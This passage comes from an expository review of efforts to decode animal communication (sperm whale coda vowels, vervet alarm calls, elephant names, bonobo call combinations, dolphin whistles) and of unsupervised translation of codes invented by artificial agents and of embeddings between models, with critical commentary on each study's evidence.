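Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, followed up the clue about frequency. They removed the silences between clicks and examined the joined clicks with software that phoneticians use on human vowels.

A human vowel starts as a series of pulses from the vocal folds. The mouth and throat strengthen some frequencies, called formants, and moving the tongue shifts them, which turns an "ah" into an "ee". A sperm whale makes its pulses with a pair of "phonic lips" in its nose. The researchers suggest that a nearby air sac then strengthens some frequencies, as the human mouth does. They calculate that changing the sac's length by less than a centimetre would be enough to produce the shifts they observed.

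The researchers examined 1,375 codas made by whales that were wearing the tag at the time. Some codas, which they named a-codas, had one formant below 10 kHz, at about 5,800 Hz. Others, which they named i-codas, had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. In 78% of codas, every click was the same kind. If each click were a or i at random with equal probability, only one in 16 five-click codas would have all its clicks the same. A few codas had formants that rose or fell from click to click, which the researchers compare to diphthongs, the gliding vowels in words like "cow".

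The consistency shows that the pattern belongs to whole codas, but it is weaker evidence that whales choose the pattern. A whale's depth and the air in its head could also keep the pattern consistent, because they barely change during a coda, which lasts less than two seconds. Depth had a correlation of 0.59 with the main frequency. Whales also switched between a and i from one coda to the next and made both at various depths, which is better evidence of control. When two tagged whales were close together, both tags recorded the same pattern in 17 codas, so the microphone's position probably didn't cause the pattern.

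Some choices in the analysis favour a neat result. The researchers left out three whales with 53 codas between them, because none of those codas was an i-coda and there were too few to tell why. The software's labels matched human labels for 80% to 100% of each whale's codas, but the researchers had picked its settings for each whale to maximise that agreement.

In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, outside biologists objected to both the word "vowel" and the evidence. Rendell called the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense" and said nothing showed that whales respond to the pattern. He also suspected that the pattern was an artefact, because each click is several pulses in quick succession, and these can add ripples to a recording that look like formants. Beguš replied that the team had been careful and had found the pattern in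 other laboratories' recordings, though they had not yet published that work. The published study also partly answers the objection about artefacts. To check individual clicks, the researchers measured only 3.5 milliseconds around the first pulse, which should exclude most of the later ones. The hand labels relied on longer stretches of sound, so the objection still partly applies to them.

Stephanie King of the University of Bristol thought the pattern was more likely to reflect arousal, because many animals sound different when they are alert. Gero agreed that it might encode an emotional state. Denise Herzing, who studies dolphins at Florida Atlantic University, thought the pattern was worth exploring but disliked the name, because readers may assume that the whales have something like human language. She said unfounded claims about dolphins in the 1960s and 1970s had held back research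 in her field for a long time.

Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues had anticipated the complaint. They write that their terms are "analogical and not taxonomic", and that human vowels distinguish meanings while coda vowels have no established function. That defence is fair for specialist readers, but "vowel" in a headline suggests that the whales have words.

### Patterns in the coda vowels

Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, asked whether a- and i-codas follow rules like those of human sounds. Their dataset was the familiar 3,948 codas, from 15 whales, but they analysed only the codas of whichever whale was wearing the tag, a little over 1,100. A poster of the study gives the main results:

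- The 1+1+3 type was a or i about equally often, while several other types were mostly a.
- The a-codas lasted longer than the i-codas. (Scientific American reported the reverse.)
- The durations of i-codas formed two groups, short and long, in at least three of the four whales with enough data.
- Whales differed in their usual speed. An a-coda lasted about 1.11 seconds for a whale called Atwood and 1.28 for one called Pinchy.
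- When a whale switched from a to i or back, the first click of the new coda was more likely to be of the wrong kind. The odds were nearly four times as high as when it did not switch.

The researchers compare the mismatched first click to coarticulation, in which one speech sound affects its neighbour, as when the "d" nearly disappears from "handbag". In *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'* (Kemeny, 2026), Maël Leroux, who studies primates at the University of Rennes and was not involved in the research, called this one of the most striking results. Simon Townsend of the University of Zurich asked in the same article how much of a role these sounds play in meaning.

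Beguš argues that such patterns would not appear if the vowels were a random side effect of clicking. This rules out pure noise but not King's explanation. If an excited whale both clicks differently and tenses its nose, the type of coda and the type of vowel would go together without either meaning anything. Beguš told Scientific American, in *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, that the team does not know for certain whether the vowels carry meaning. Mason Youngblood of Stony Brook University, who was not involved, said in the same article that the sounds can undeniably convey more information than people had thought. Whether they actually do depends on what the whales notice.

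### What codas are known to do

Researchers have good evidence for one function of codas. Sperm whales belong to clans with their own sets of codas, and they appear to use some of these to show which clan they belong to. *Are we really about to talk to whales?* (Rendell, 2024) notes that dialects differ more between whales that have more contact. *Evidence from sperm whale clans of symbolic marking in non-human cetaceans* (Hersh et al., 2022) had shown this using more than 23,000 codas from across the Pacific. The difference appeared only in the codas most typical of each clan, as expected if those codas mark clan membership. Researchers could not have found this pattern from the codas alone, because they also needed to know where each clan lived.

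Attempts to connect codas with behaviour are more recent. *WhaleLM*, which trained language models on codas and behaviour from the eastern Caribbean, found that the next coda depends on up to eight earlier ones and on their order. David Gruber, Project CETI's founder, said in April 2026 that the team was starting to predict simple behaviour, such as diving, from the whales' calls. Such predictions would be useful grounding, but they would not by themselves translate the calls. People breathe differently before they dive into a pool, and an observer could learn to predict the dive from the breath even though the breath doesn't mean "I am going to dive".

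In July 2026 the team reported a possible connection between codas and ships, after comparing nearly 1,400 codas from 15 tagged whales with records of passing vessels. *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (Kemeny, 2026) reports that the whales produced shorter codas and more a-codas when ships were near. Beguš called this perhaps "the first glimpse of meaning" in the vowels. Gruber was more cautious, saying that nobody knows whether the whales are talking about the boats or coping with the noise. The increase in a-codas may also be partly a measurement error. Researchers recognise an i-coda by its two formants, and they found codas harder to classify in noise, so they may have mistaken some i-codas with a hidden formant for a-codas.

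A model can learn to generate codas without learning what they mean. Rendell made this general point in 2024, when he told The New York Times that a model could certainly learn to produce whale-like sequences, "but that's all you get". Paradise and colleagues (2025) built *WhAM* by taking a model trained on music and training it further on about 10,000 recorded codas. It can turn any sound into something like a coda. The researchers compared the statistics of real and synthetic codas and had marine biologists judge them by ear. The model's internal representations also helped identify a coda's rhythm, vowel and the social unit it came from. The paper's full title is *Towards A Translative Model of Sperm Whale Vocalization*, but the model translates one sound into another, and nothing in its training connects a sound with what a whale means by it.

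None of these studies ran a decoder of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues analysed. Beguš, Leban and Gero wrote in August 2026 that researchers did not understand what codas refer to. Sharma and colleagues think playback experiments will be necessary, but they want to know the structure first so that they can test one feature at a time. They also worry that playback could have lasting effects on a small and vulnerable population. If Paradise, Gruber and Kalai are right that a translator can be checked without interaction, checking a whale translator would not require playback.

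### Playing alarm calls to monkeys

Researchers have learned something about what calls mean in several other animals. All of them knew something about the situations in which the animals called, and most also replayed calls.

In the classic case, Thomas Struhsaker noticed in the 1960s that vervet monkeys in Kenya gave different alarm calls for different predators. This was not enough to label the calls "leopard", "eagle" and "snake", because they could have expressed different degrees of fear. The listeners might also have been reacting to the predator, not the call.

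Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler tested whether monkeys' alarm calls express only fear in *Monkey Responses to Three Different Alarm Calls* (1980). They hid a loudspeaker near the monkeys when no predator was around, played a recorded alarm and filmed the group for ten seconds before and after. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into trees for a leopard alarm, look up for an eagle alarm and look down for a snake alarm. Changing the length and loudness of the recordings had little effect on these responses. It should have had more if the calls expressed only fear.

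The experiment shows that a monkey can know what to do from the call alone, but not whether the call is best translated as "leopard" or "run up a tree". Price and colleagues found in *Vervets Revisited* (2015) that males also give barks very similar to their leopard alarms during fights with other monkeys, where "leopard" would be the wrong translation.

Playback can also show how quickly animals learn what a new sound means. For *Conserved alarm calls but rapid auditory learning in monkey responses to novel flying objects* (2019), Wegdell, Hammerschmidt and Fischer flew a drone over green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, in Senegal. The monkeys gave a call much like the vervets' eagle alarm. When the researchers later played the drone's sound from the ground, the monkeys scanned the sky. They had learned what the sound meant from very little experience, because they had seen what made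 it.

### Names in elephants' calls

Elephants rumble to each other at close range and over long distances. Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, collected 469 rumbles recorded over several decades from two populations in Kenya. The rumbles came from 101 callers and were meant for 117 receivers. Observers had inferred the intended receiver of each call from the circumstances, such as which elephant a mother was separated from or which calf she was tending.

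The researchers trained a classifier to predict which elephant a call was meant for from its sound. It was right for 27.5% of the calls, compared with about 8% when they gave it meaningless data as a control. They then played 17 elephants two calls each, one originally made to that elephant and one made by the same caller to a different elephant. The elephants approached the loudspeaker and answered sooner when the call had been meant for them. Both calls came from the same caller because an elephant might otherwise have responded sooner to a friend's voice.

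The elephants' calls contain something like a name, but nobody knows which part of the rumble it is. The researchers also could not establish that different elephants use the same name for the same individual. Researchers can sometimes tell whom a call is for without being able to interpret any of it. They could do this because each recording was labeled with one fact about its meaning, so the labels were a partial form of paired examples.

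### Combinations of bonobo calls

In *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) inferred the meanings of calls solely from the circumstances in which they were made. For each of 700 recordings from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, they noted more than 300 features of the situation, including what the caller was doing, what was happening around it and what happened after the call.

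Berthet and colleagues placed each bonobo call in a space according to the events around it, much as word embeddings place words according to the words around them, so calls used in similar situations end up close together. They then placed combinations of two calls in the same space, and counted a combination as compositional if it had its own meaning and that meaning was related to the meanings of both parts.

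Four of the bonobos' call combinations qualified. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other instead of just adding to it. The researchers compare this to the phrase "bad dancer," in which "bad" describes the dancing, whereas a "blond dancer" is someone who is blond and a dancer. The bonobos use one combination, a peep joined to a whistle, in delicate social situations, such as before mating.

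This is the closest thing to a bonobo dictionary, and it required no playback. But it can only link calls to meanings that the observers thought to write down, and it shows when bonobos use a combination, not what listeners take from it. Playback can show what listeners take from a combination. Suzuki, Wheatcroft and Griesser (2016) tested this in Japanese tits in *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*. The birds have one call that makes others look around for danger and another that makes them approach. When the researchers played the two in the normal order, the birds did both. When they reversed the order, the birds rarely did either, so the order matters to the birds themselves.

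### Dolphin whistles that are not names

Each bottlenose dolphin develops a signature whistle, which works rather like a name. Laela Sayigh and her colleagues have studied a community in Sarasota Bay, Florida, for decades. During brief catch-and-release health checks, researchers put suction-cup microphones on the animals' heads, so they know which dolphin made each whistle. They have recorded nearly 300 dolphins this way.

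Because the researchers knew the dolphins' signature whistles, they could set them aside and study the rest. *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types by wild dolphins* (2025) identifies 22 types of whistle that several dolphins share. The researchers played two of the most common types to wild dolphins and filmed the reactions with drones. One often made the dolphins swim away, so it may be an alarm. Dolphins seem to produce the other when they meet something unexpected, and the researchers suggest it could be a kind of query.

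The work won the first Coller-Dolittle Prize, worth $100,000, in 2025. Researchers have recorded known individuals for decades in this group, one of the best-studied groups of wild animals in the world, but so far they have only tentative interpretations of two signal types and none for the other 20.

### Simulated electric fish

Researchers can build an imitation of an animal's situation instead of observing the real one. Elephantnose fish produce short electric pulses to sense their surroundings and to communicate. Researchers have difficulty telling which fish produced which pulse when they record several at once.

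Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Electro-communication and Electro-sensing in Weakly Electric Fish using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained artificial fish to look for food in a virtual tank. Each fish is a small neural network that decides where to swim and when to pulse. The training rewarded each fish for its own success but not for communicating. The artificial fish still came to behave like real ones in some ways. The gaps between their pulses had a similar distribution, with a few very long gaps, and some fish pulsed less and relied on their neighbours' pulses to find food.

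A simulation is useful for decoding because it records everything, including what each fish sensed before every pulse. Researchers can also cut off one fish's access to another's signals and see what changes. In a test with two fish, being able to sense each other's pulses affected how much food they found. If the artificial fish used a pattern of pulses for some purpose, biologists could look for the same pattern in real fish.

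The inference from the simulation to the animal is the weak step, because two codes can have similar statistics and different meanings, like the two readings of the temperature log. Biologists can use a simulation to form a hypothesis about what a fish's pulse means, but they would still have to test it on real fish.

### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi argue in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023) that better machine learning will not by itself let people talk to animals. They set three conditions for success. The person or machine must use the animal's own signals, without teaching it new ones. The communication must work in several kinds of situation, not just one, such as courtship or danger. And the animal must respond as it would to another member of its species.

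No existing success meets all the conditions. A parrot that learns English words fails the first. Playing recorded calls to vervet monkeys meets the first and arguably the third, but only for alarms. A robot honeybee can perform the waggle dance, which bees use to show each other where food is, and some bees then fly in the right direction. But this isn't a conversation, and the dance covers only one subject.

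Yovel and Rechavi's deeper objection is that people have to choose the situations that calls are matched to. An algorithm can learn which calls go with feeding and which with fighting only because someone has divided the animal's life into those categories, and an animal with different senses may divide it differently. Many of the questions people most want to ask, such as how an animal feels, may also have no equivalent in its signals, in which case more data would not make them translatable.

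Their argument is strongest against free conversation and weaker against the more modest aim of reading some of the messages, which Yovel has done himself. For *Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior* (2016), he, Yosef Prat and Mor Taub recorded and filmed captive Egyptian fruit bats around the clock for 75 days and analysed nearly 15,000 calls, almost all from quarrels. Software classified the calls by sound alone, according to whether two bats were arguing over food, a sleeping place, an unwanted mating attempt or sitting too close. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers chose these four categories themselves and assigned them by watching the videos, so the software could not have learned any fifth kind that the bats might recognise but that looks the same on film.

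## Experiments on codes invented by artificial agents

Researchers who train artificial agents have a complete record of the situations the agents communicate about, whereas biologists have to guess which features of a situation matter to a whale or a bat. The researchers can hide this record from a decoder and then use it to grade the decoder's translations. In the main experiment of this kind, by Levy and colleagues, the system often identified the general subject of a photograph but was unreliable about details. It had no paired examples, though it had a good deal of other help.

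### How invented codes differ from human languages

A decoder may be misled if it expects an emergent code to resemble a human language. Common words in human languages tend to be short (Zipf's law of abbreviation). In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found that neural networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, and that messages in general were close to the maximum length. Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, and training did not discourage the sender from using them. *LazImpa* (2020) reports that agents do develop an efficient code under pressure to be brief, as long as the pressure does not start too early in training. Agents billed for every token are under similar pressure, so such inefficient codes may be rare outside the laboratory.

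Limiting agents to a small set of symbols does not make their code compositional either, as Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) showed that the result depends heavily on how the agents are trained. Their agents first built up a set of code words in rounds where all the target pictures shared one feature, such as being blue, and then combined these words to describe whole objects. On artificial objects with five attributes each, the receiver was always right and every code word matched one concept. When the agents skipped the first stage, the receiver was right 25% of the time, and the best matching of words to concepts also scored 25%.

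The same researchers hid the attributes in pictures of QR codes. Agents that skipped the first stage were right 98% of the time, but their matching score was only 17%. So agents can communicate almost perfectly in a code whose parts don't correspond to human concepts. The codes were also less compositional for real photographs than for simple shapes. The researchers chose the concepts for the first stage, so the agents learned human categories from their training data.

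A code may also describe features that people have no words for. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that the two agents in each pair came to represent images almost identically, but their representations did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects shown. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, replaced the photographs with random numbers, and in one of three attempts the agents still won more than 90% of their games.

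Yao and colleagues then trained a language model on these agents' messages about random numbers before training it on a small amount of Hebrew. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 388 on Hebrew, compared with 375 when the messages were about photographs and 446 when it was not trained on messages first. Messages about random numbers were therefore nearly as useful as messages about photographs, so language-like statistics are not good evidence that a code has an English translation.

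### Codes learned from reward, and codes from language models

How agents learn a code affects how much anyone could read from it. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) gave a sender network worked examples of a change to a coloured grid, such as rotating it and then swapping two colours. The sender transmitted eight symbols from an alphabet of 32, and a receiver network had to make the same change to a new grid using only those symbols. Some senders learned only from a reward for the receiver's success. Others learned from the gradient of the receiver's error, which indicates how changing each symbol would have affected that error.

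To measure what the messages revealed, Capone labelled half of them with the rules behind them and used a simple decoder to predict the rules behind the rest. With 239 families of rules, the decoder was right 42% of the time for gradient-trained senders and 9% for reward-trained ones, compared with 0.4% for guessing. The reward-trained senders had only about 50 messages for all 239 families, so they used the same message for many different rules, and labelled examples cannot help a decoder tell those rules apart.

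Reward can also produce a code with no content. In Capone's experiments, senders that faced every kind of problem from the start tended to send nearly the same message whatever the input. Once that happens, the receiver learns to ignore the messages, and the sender gains nothing by varying them. In Capone's small pilot with two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same failure occurred in all eight runs with reward alone. Adding a training term that favoured input-dependent messages usually prevented it, but the models still solved only 6% to 8% of new three-step problems, compared with 1.3% for a control.

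Larger language models can invent shared words without retraining. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues showed agents computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts. In each round, two agents looked at the same picture and each offered an invented word for it. They then compared the two words and adjusted their confidence in each. Two agents needed an average of 16 rounds to agree almost completely on names for three pictures, while twenty agents with ten pictures needed about 4,600.

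To connect these names to English, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues used CLIP, a model that gives images and text comparable embeddings, to find the English words closest to each picture. The links were sensible, but no one could have found them without the pictures, because each invented word is an arbitrary name with no parts to compare. The abbreviations in the alien-patient game, such as "@L12gA", are much easier to work on because they preserve pieces of English.

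### The first translation without paired examples

Levy and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to translate an emergent code without paired examples. Their agents played referential games with MSCOCO, a public collection of about 118,000 training photographs. It sorts objects into 80 categories and 12 broader supercategories, and each photograph has five captions. The researchers chose the nine distractors in four ways:

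- In the Random game, the distractors came from anywhere in the collection, so a giraffe might appear with a fire hydrant.
- In the Inter-category game, each distractor came from a different category, and none came from the target's. The pictures could still overlap, as when a cycling scene and a tennis scene both include a person.
- In the Supercategory game, the distractors came from the same broad group, so a giraffe might appear with a cow.
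- In the Category game, the distractors came from the target's own category, so the agents had to tell one picture of a giraffe from others.

Each message had six symbols from an alphabet of 64, followed by a fixed end marker. The sender and receiver used the same image-recognition network, trained beforehand on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The agents therefore started with the same visual features, which human labels had shaped. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how far their results generalise. They trained each kind of agent five times from different random starting points and translated three of the resulting codes for each game.

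The translation system learned in three steps:

1. It started from XLM, a language model trained on a large amount of English.
2. The researchers trained it further on the agents' messages and on MSCOCO captions, so that one model could represent both.
3. It then practised restoring damaged sentences and translating back and forth, as the systems for French and English had done.

The system never learned which message went with which photograph or caption. Afterwards, the researchers scored each translation against the closest of the photograph's captions and used CLIP to measure how well the translation matched the photograph.

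One comparison used messages from untrained agents, which should contain little for a translator to find. The other used about 30,000 Chinese captions in place of the agents' messages, to see how the system would handle a real language.

| Source | Receiver's accuracy | Message entropy | BLEU | Image match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | 78.4% | 7.71 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Category | 70.5% | 6.78 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
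| Random | 80.2% | 7.79 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Supercategory | 77.4% | 9.27 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 14.34 | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | – | 5.65 | – |

All four codes had higher BLEU scores than either comparison. But real captions had an image match of 0.29, so even the best code scored less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' messages to real captions.

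Some translations were very good. For a photograph captioned "Two men are playing a video game together", the system produced exactly that sentence. Others kept the scene but changed what was in it, as when a dog on a bed with a stuffed animal became a child on a bed with a stuffed animal. These examples come from the system's 1,000 best translations by BLEU score.

The Chinese comparison shows that a system can reach a BLEU score of 5.65 and still get basic content wrong. In one example, the system translated a caption about two zebras strolling across grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Chinese, because the system had far fewer Chinese captions than agent messages to learn from, so it does not show that these codes are easier to translate than Chinese.

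### How much of the message got through?

The translations could look good for reasons that have little to do with decoding, most importantly because the English captions described the same collection of photographs that the agents saw. Marchisio and colleagues' French system did far worse with English text from a different source, and the choice of English text could matter as much for an agent code. Levy and colleagues did not test their system with English from another source, such as news.

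The researchers also tried many combinations of alphabet size and message length before they began translating, and kept the ones with the best results. That is normal for a first experiment, but it means the scores are for favourable codes, while an investigator would have to translate whatever code the agents use.

The system often added details, such as a mouse beside a laptop or a dog on a beach where the caption mentioned only people. Levy and colleagues call this hallucination and suspect that the system had learned a typical caption length and kept writing after it had used up the content of the message. These errors are hard to catch because the prior cannot rule out invented details that are typical of the subject, like the mouse.

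Retraining the agents from a different starting point also changed which photographs the system translated well, and scores for the same photographs had almost no correlation between runs. Levy and colleagues conclude that each run produces a code with its own structure. This is reasonable, but the result is surprising because one would expect some photographs to be easier than others in any code. The low correlation could also mean that much of the variation in the scores is noise. Either way, an investigator could not use success with one code to judge which messages to trust in the next.

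### What would an unrelated caption score?

The comparison with untrained agents doesn't separate the ability to write captions from the ability to understand messages. Levy and colleagues measured the share of word sequences in each set of translations that didn't appear in the training text. It was 57% to 70% for the four codes and 100% for the untrained agents. The system had apparently translated the untrained agents' messages into garbled text, which would have scored close to zero even if the system had guessed the subject correctly.

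A better comparison would be a fluent caption for the wrong photograph. One of the system's translations was "A man riding a skateboard down a street." Another photograph in the same study had the caption "A red and white double decker bus driving down a street." The following calculation, which is not in the paper, scores the skateboard sentence as a translation of the bus caption. Counting full stops as words, the skateboard sentence has 9 words and the bus caption has 12. They share 5 single words, 3 pairs, 2 triples and 1 sequence of four:

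BLEU = 100 · e^(1 − 12/9) · (5/9 · 3/8 · 2/7 · 1/6)^(1/4) ≈ 23.

The exponential is a penalty for being too short. The result is more than twice the average score of the best code, although the sentence doesn't mention a bus. This pair is an extreme case, chosen because both sentences end in the same stock phrase, and most unrelated pairs would score much lower. But captions are full of phrases like "on a table" and "in front of", and keeping the best of five scores gives each translation five chances to match such a phrase.

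The study doesn't report the average score for unrelated captions. It would be easy to find by shuffling the finished translations among the photographs and scoring them again. The difference between the original and shuffled scores would measure how much the system had learned from each message. The same test would help interpret the image-match scores, because a fluent caption for the wrong photograph might also score above 0.151.

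Separate evidence indicates that the messages contain information about the subject of the photograph. Levy and colleagues took photographs with a single labelled concept and predicted each one's supercategory by choosing the supercategory that most often went with its message. Across the 12 supercategories, their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.643. For 67% of messages, more than half the photographs belonged to one supercategory. A translator could learn from a message that the picture shows an animal or a vehicle. But this test used labels, so it measures what the code contains rather than what the translation system found without labels.

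The researchers also translated captions into agent messages. In this direction, the Category code scored 39.3 BLEU and the Supercategory code 14.6, which they take as evidence that simpler codes are easier to translate. Some of the difference may arise because messages in the Category code are very repetitive. One printed example is s53 six times in a row. A system that had learned only which messages are common would often get several symbols right.

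### The richest code translated worst

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that richer languages are easier to decode, all else being equal. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the richest code came from the Supercategory game. It used 73% of the available symbols and had the highest message entropy, which measures how unpredictable the messages are, but its translations had the lowest BLEU score.

Message entropy also gives a rough size for each code, though this calculation is not in either paper. A code with an entropy of H bits is as unpredictable as an even choice among 2^H messages. The table's entropies then correspond to about 110 effective messages for the Category code, 210 for Inter-category, 220 for Random and 620 for Supercategory. Levy and colleagues don't give the unit, but it is probably bits. If the agents sent one message for each of the 118,287 training photographs, the entropy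 in natural logarithms could be at most about 11.7, but the untrained agents' entropy is 14.34.

In the earlier calculation for a code of 64 symbols, the theorem required at least 1.1 million distinct texts. Even the Supercategory code's effective number of messages is nearly 2,000 times smaller. An agent may send more distinct messages than the effective number suggests, since many may be rare, but rare messages are unlikely to make up such a large difference.

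This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a small error only when a language is large enough. A decoder can do better than the guarantee if it has other clues, and this one had English captions on the right subject and could use the uneven frequencies of the messages. It also met a much lower standard. Under the strict measure of error, which counts any difference in the translation as a mistake, nearly all of its translations would probably be wrong.

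The poor result for the Supercategory code doesn't contradict the theory either. The theory applies to comparisons between languages that have the same common ground with English, but changing the distractors also changes what the agents need to talk about. A sender that has to distinguish a giraffe from a cow may use its extra messages for differences that captions leave out. The Inter-category game rewards the sender for conveying what kind of thing is in the picture, which captions nearly always mention. Levy and colleagues explain the Inter-category code's higher score in much the same way. The entropies also varied so much between training runs that the ranking by richness is uncertain. Testing the theory would require making a code larger while keeping its subject matter the same.

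The codes are small, and between 93% and 99% of the test messages had already appeared in training. With only a few hundred common messages, the system could succeed by matching groups of photographs with typical captions, without learning what any symbol means. It also could not have recovered many details. One message from the Random game became "A person in a blue shirt is holding a cell phone", while the caption described a black shirt. With about 220 effective messages for every kind of photograph, the code could convey little about shirt colour, so the colour probably came from the English model.

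Levy and colleagues also compared translation scores with measures of compositionality. Codes tended to translate better when their messages corresponded closely to whole concepts, and worse when each symbol or position stood for one attribute. The second result would be surprising if the system were building a dictionary symbol by symbol. But these correlations are weak evidence, because each game had only three translated codes.

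### Using the situation behind each message

Andreas and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the situations in which agents and people sent their messages. Let β(z) be a listener's belief about the sender's situation after receiving message z. Their translator replaces z with the human phrase z′ that has the lowest value of

q(z, z′) = E[KL(β(z) ‖ β(z′))].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. E averages it over the situations in which the two messages might occur. Andreas and colleagues proved that if q is at most D, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2D) in average reward, where rewards range from 0 to 1. If D is 0.005, for example, the loss is at most 0.1. A translation that preserves beliefs therefore preserves most of the message's practical value.

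The results were modest in the complicated driving game. Andreas and colleagues recorded nearly 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages, and tested whether a simulated human listener could tell which of two situations a message came from. The listener was right 77% of the time with messages from people and 57% with agents' messages translated by the belief method, where guessing would give 50%. A more conventional translator, which chose the phrase most likely to accompany the message, scored 45%. The belief method also did best in simpler games about colours and birds.

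This method requires access to the agent itself, not just a log, because the translator has to know how likely the agent would be to send a given message in any situation. Andreas and Klein (2017) developed the idea in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* by comparing truth conditions. They worked out which objects a human phrase would be true of, used the network's own decoder to do the same for its internal messages, and looked for phrases and messages that applied to the same objects.

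Yao and colleagues trained a translator on paired examples, matching the captions of 50,000 photographs with the messages a sender produced for them. They wanted to measure how closely a code resembles human language, so they gave the translator little training and expected more language-like codes to score higher. Across 200 snapshots of agents in training, the translation score had a correlation of 0.83 with how useful the messages were for learning Hebrew, compared with 0.74 for the agents' accuracy in the game and 0.003 for topographic similarity, a popular measure of whether similar images get similar messages.

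These correlations suggest that it is hard to judge whether a code is translatable before trying to translate it. The popular measure of structure barely predicted how much a code had in common with human language, and the better measure required pairs that an investigator would not have.

### Finding the parts of a message

Other researchers have looked for the meaningful pieces of a code before attempting whole sentences. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, start from messages paired with lists of their meanings. A morpheme is the smallest piece of a language that has a meaning, such as "ed" for the past tense in English. Suppose that "s" means a square, "st" a square with a cross in it, and "ct" a circle with a cross in it. The method then works as follows:

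1. It counts how often every piece of a message occurs with every possible meaning.
2. It selects the pair with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much the presence of one reveals about the presence of the other. Here it might select "t" and the cross, which always occur together.
3. It removes that pair wherever it occurs, which leaves "s" for the square twice and "c" for the circle once.
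4. It repeats the process until nothing remains to explain.

In tests on artificial languages whose morphemes were known, this method found them more accurately than standard methods for aligning words in translated texts. Most of its mistakes were small, such as including an extra symbol. It did worse when there were few messages, when the forms of different morphemes overlapped, or when the code was not compositional.

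Results on one emergent code show why a simple dictionary can fail. The sequence 4, 5 meant "not yellow", while 6, 12, 6, 12 meant "green or yellow". Both English phrases contain "yellow", but the two sequences share no symbols. A decoder that assumed one symbol per English word could not represent this code correctly, however many messages it had.

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, instead look for positions in the message that have the same symbol whenever the images share a known attribute. They discard positions that have the same symbol in every message, because those carry no information. In one code for pictures of two simple shapes, seven of the ten positions never changed. The other three indicated facts such as whether both shapes were solid or both were outlines.

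The method was less useful for a code about photographs of people, animals and round objects. Receivers were correct about 95% of the time, but similar images did not get similar messages. In one sender's code, a combination of symbols meant only that someone was skateboarding, and its parts had no separate meanings. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with codes like this.

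Both methods also depend on people to divide the situation into parts. Boldt and Mortensen's method needs a list that already contains "circle" and "yellow", and Vanderplaetse and colleagues had to define attributes such as "both shapes are solid" in advance. Yovel and Rechavi raised the same objection about animals. If agents distinguished pictures by camera angle and nobody had listed camera angles, neither method could name what the symbols meant.

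But these methods can reveal what a code leaves out, which is difficult for a translator that has only a log and a sample of English. In the code for two shapes, Vanderplaetse and colleagues found no pattern for the shapes' relative position. English captions often mention position, so a system trained to produce them could easily translate one of these messages as "a circle above a square". A reader could not tell from that translation that the sender had never mentioned position.

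## Experiments translating between models' embedding spaces

The codes in those experiments were made of symbols, but agents can also send each other embeddings. Researchers can now translate one text model's embeddings into another's without paired examples, in some cases almost perfectly.

### Different numbers, similar shapes

Two models given the same sentence produce lists of numbers with nothing obvious in common, because training starts from random values and doesn't tie a particular meaning to any position in the list. Suppose one model uses two numbers per word and places "cat" at (0.9, 0.1) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.3), while another places them at (−0.1, 0.9) and (−0.3, 0.8). Rotating the first model's points 90 degrees counterclockwise gives the second model's points. The distance between "cat" and "dog" is the same in both, so anything that depends only on distances works equally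 well in either.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models grow and learn from more data, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from images. They should therefore increasingly agree about which things are similar. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, proposed a stronger form of the hypothesis, conjecturing that models of the same kind, such as text models, agree closely enough for software to learn to translate between them without any paired examples.

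### How vec2vec learns a translation

Jha and colleagues' system, vec2vec, uses small networks called adapters. One adapter converts the first model's embeddings into a shared space, where a common network processes them, and another converts the result into the second model's format. A second set of adapters works in the opposite direction. Training reduces four penalties:

- **Adversarial:** As in CycleGAN, competing networks try to tell translated embeddings from real ones, both in the shared space and in the final format. This rules out translations that look like no real text's embedding, but it still allows the translator to give one text the embedding of another.
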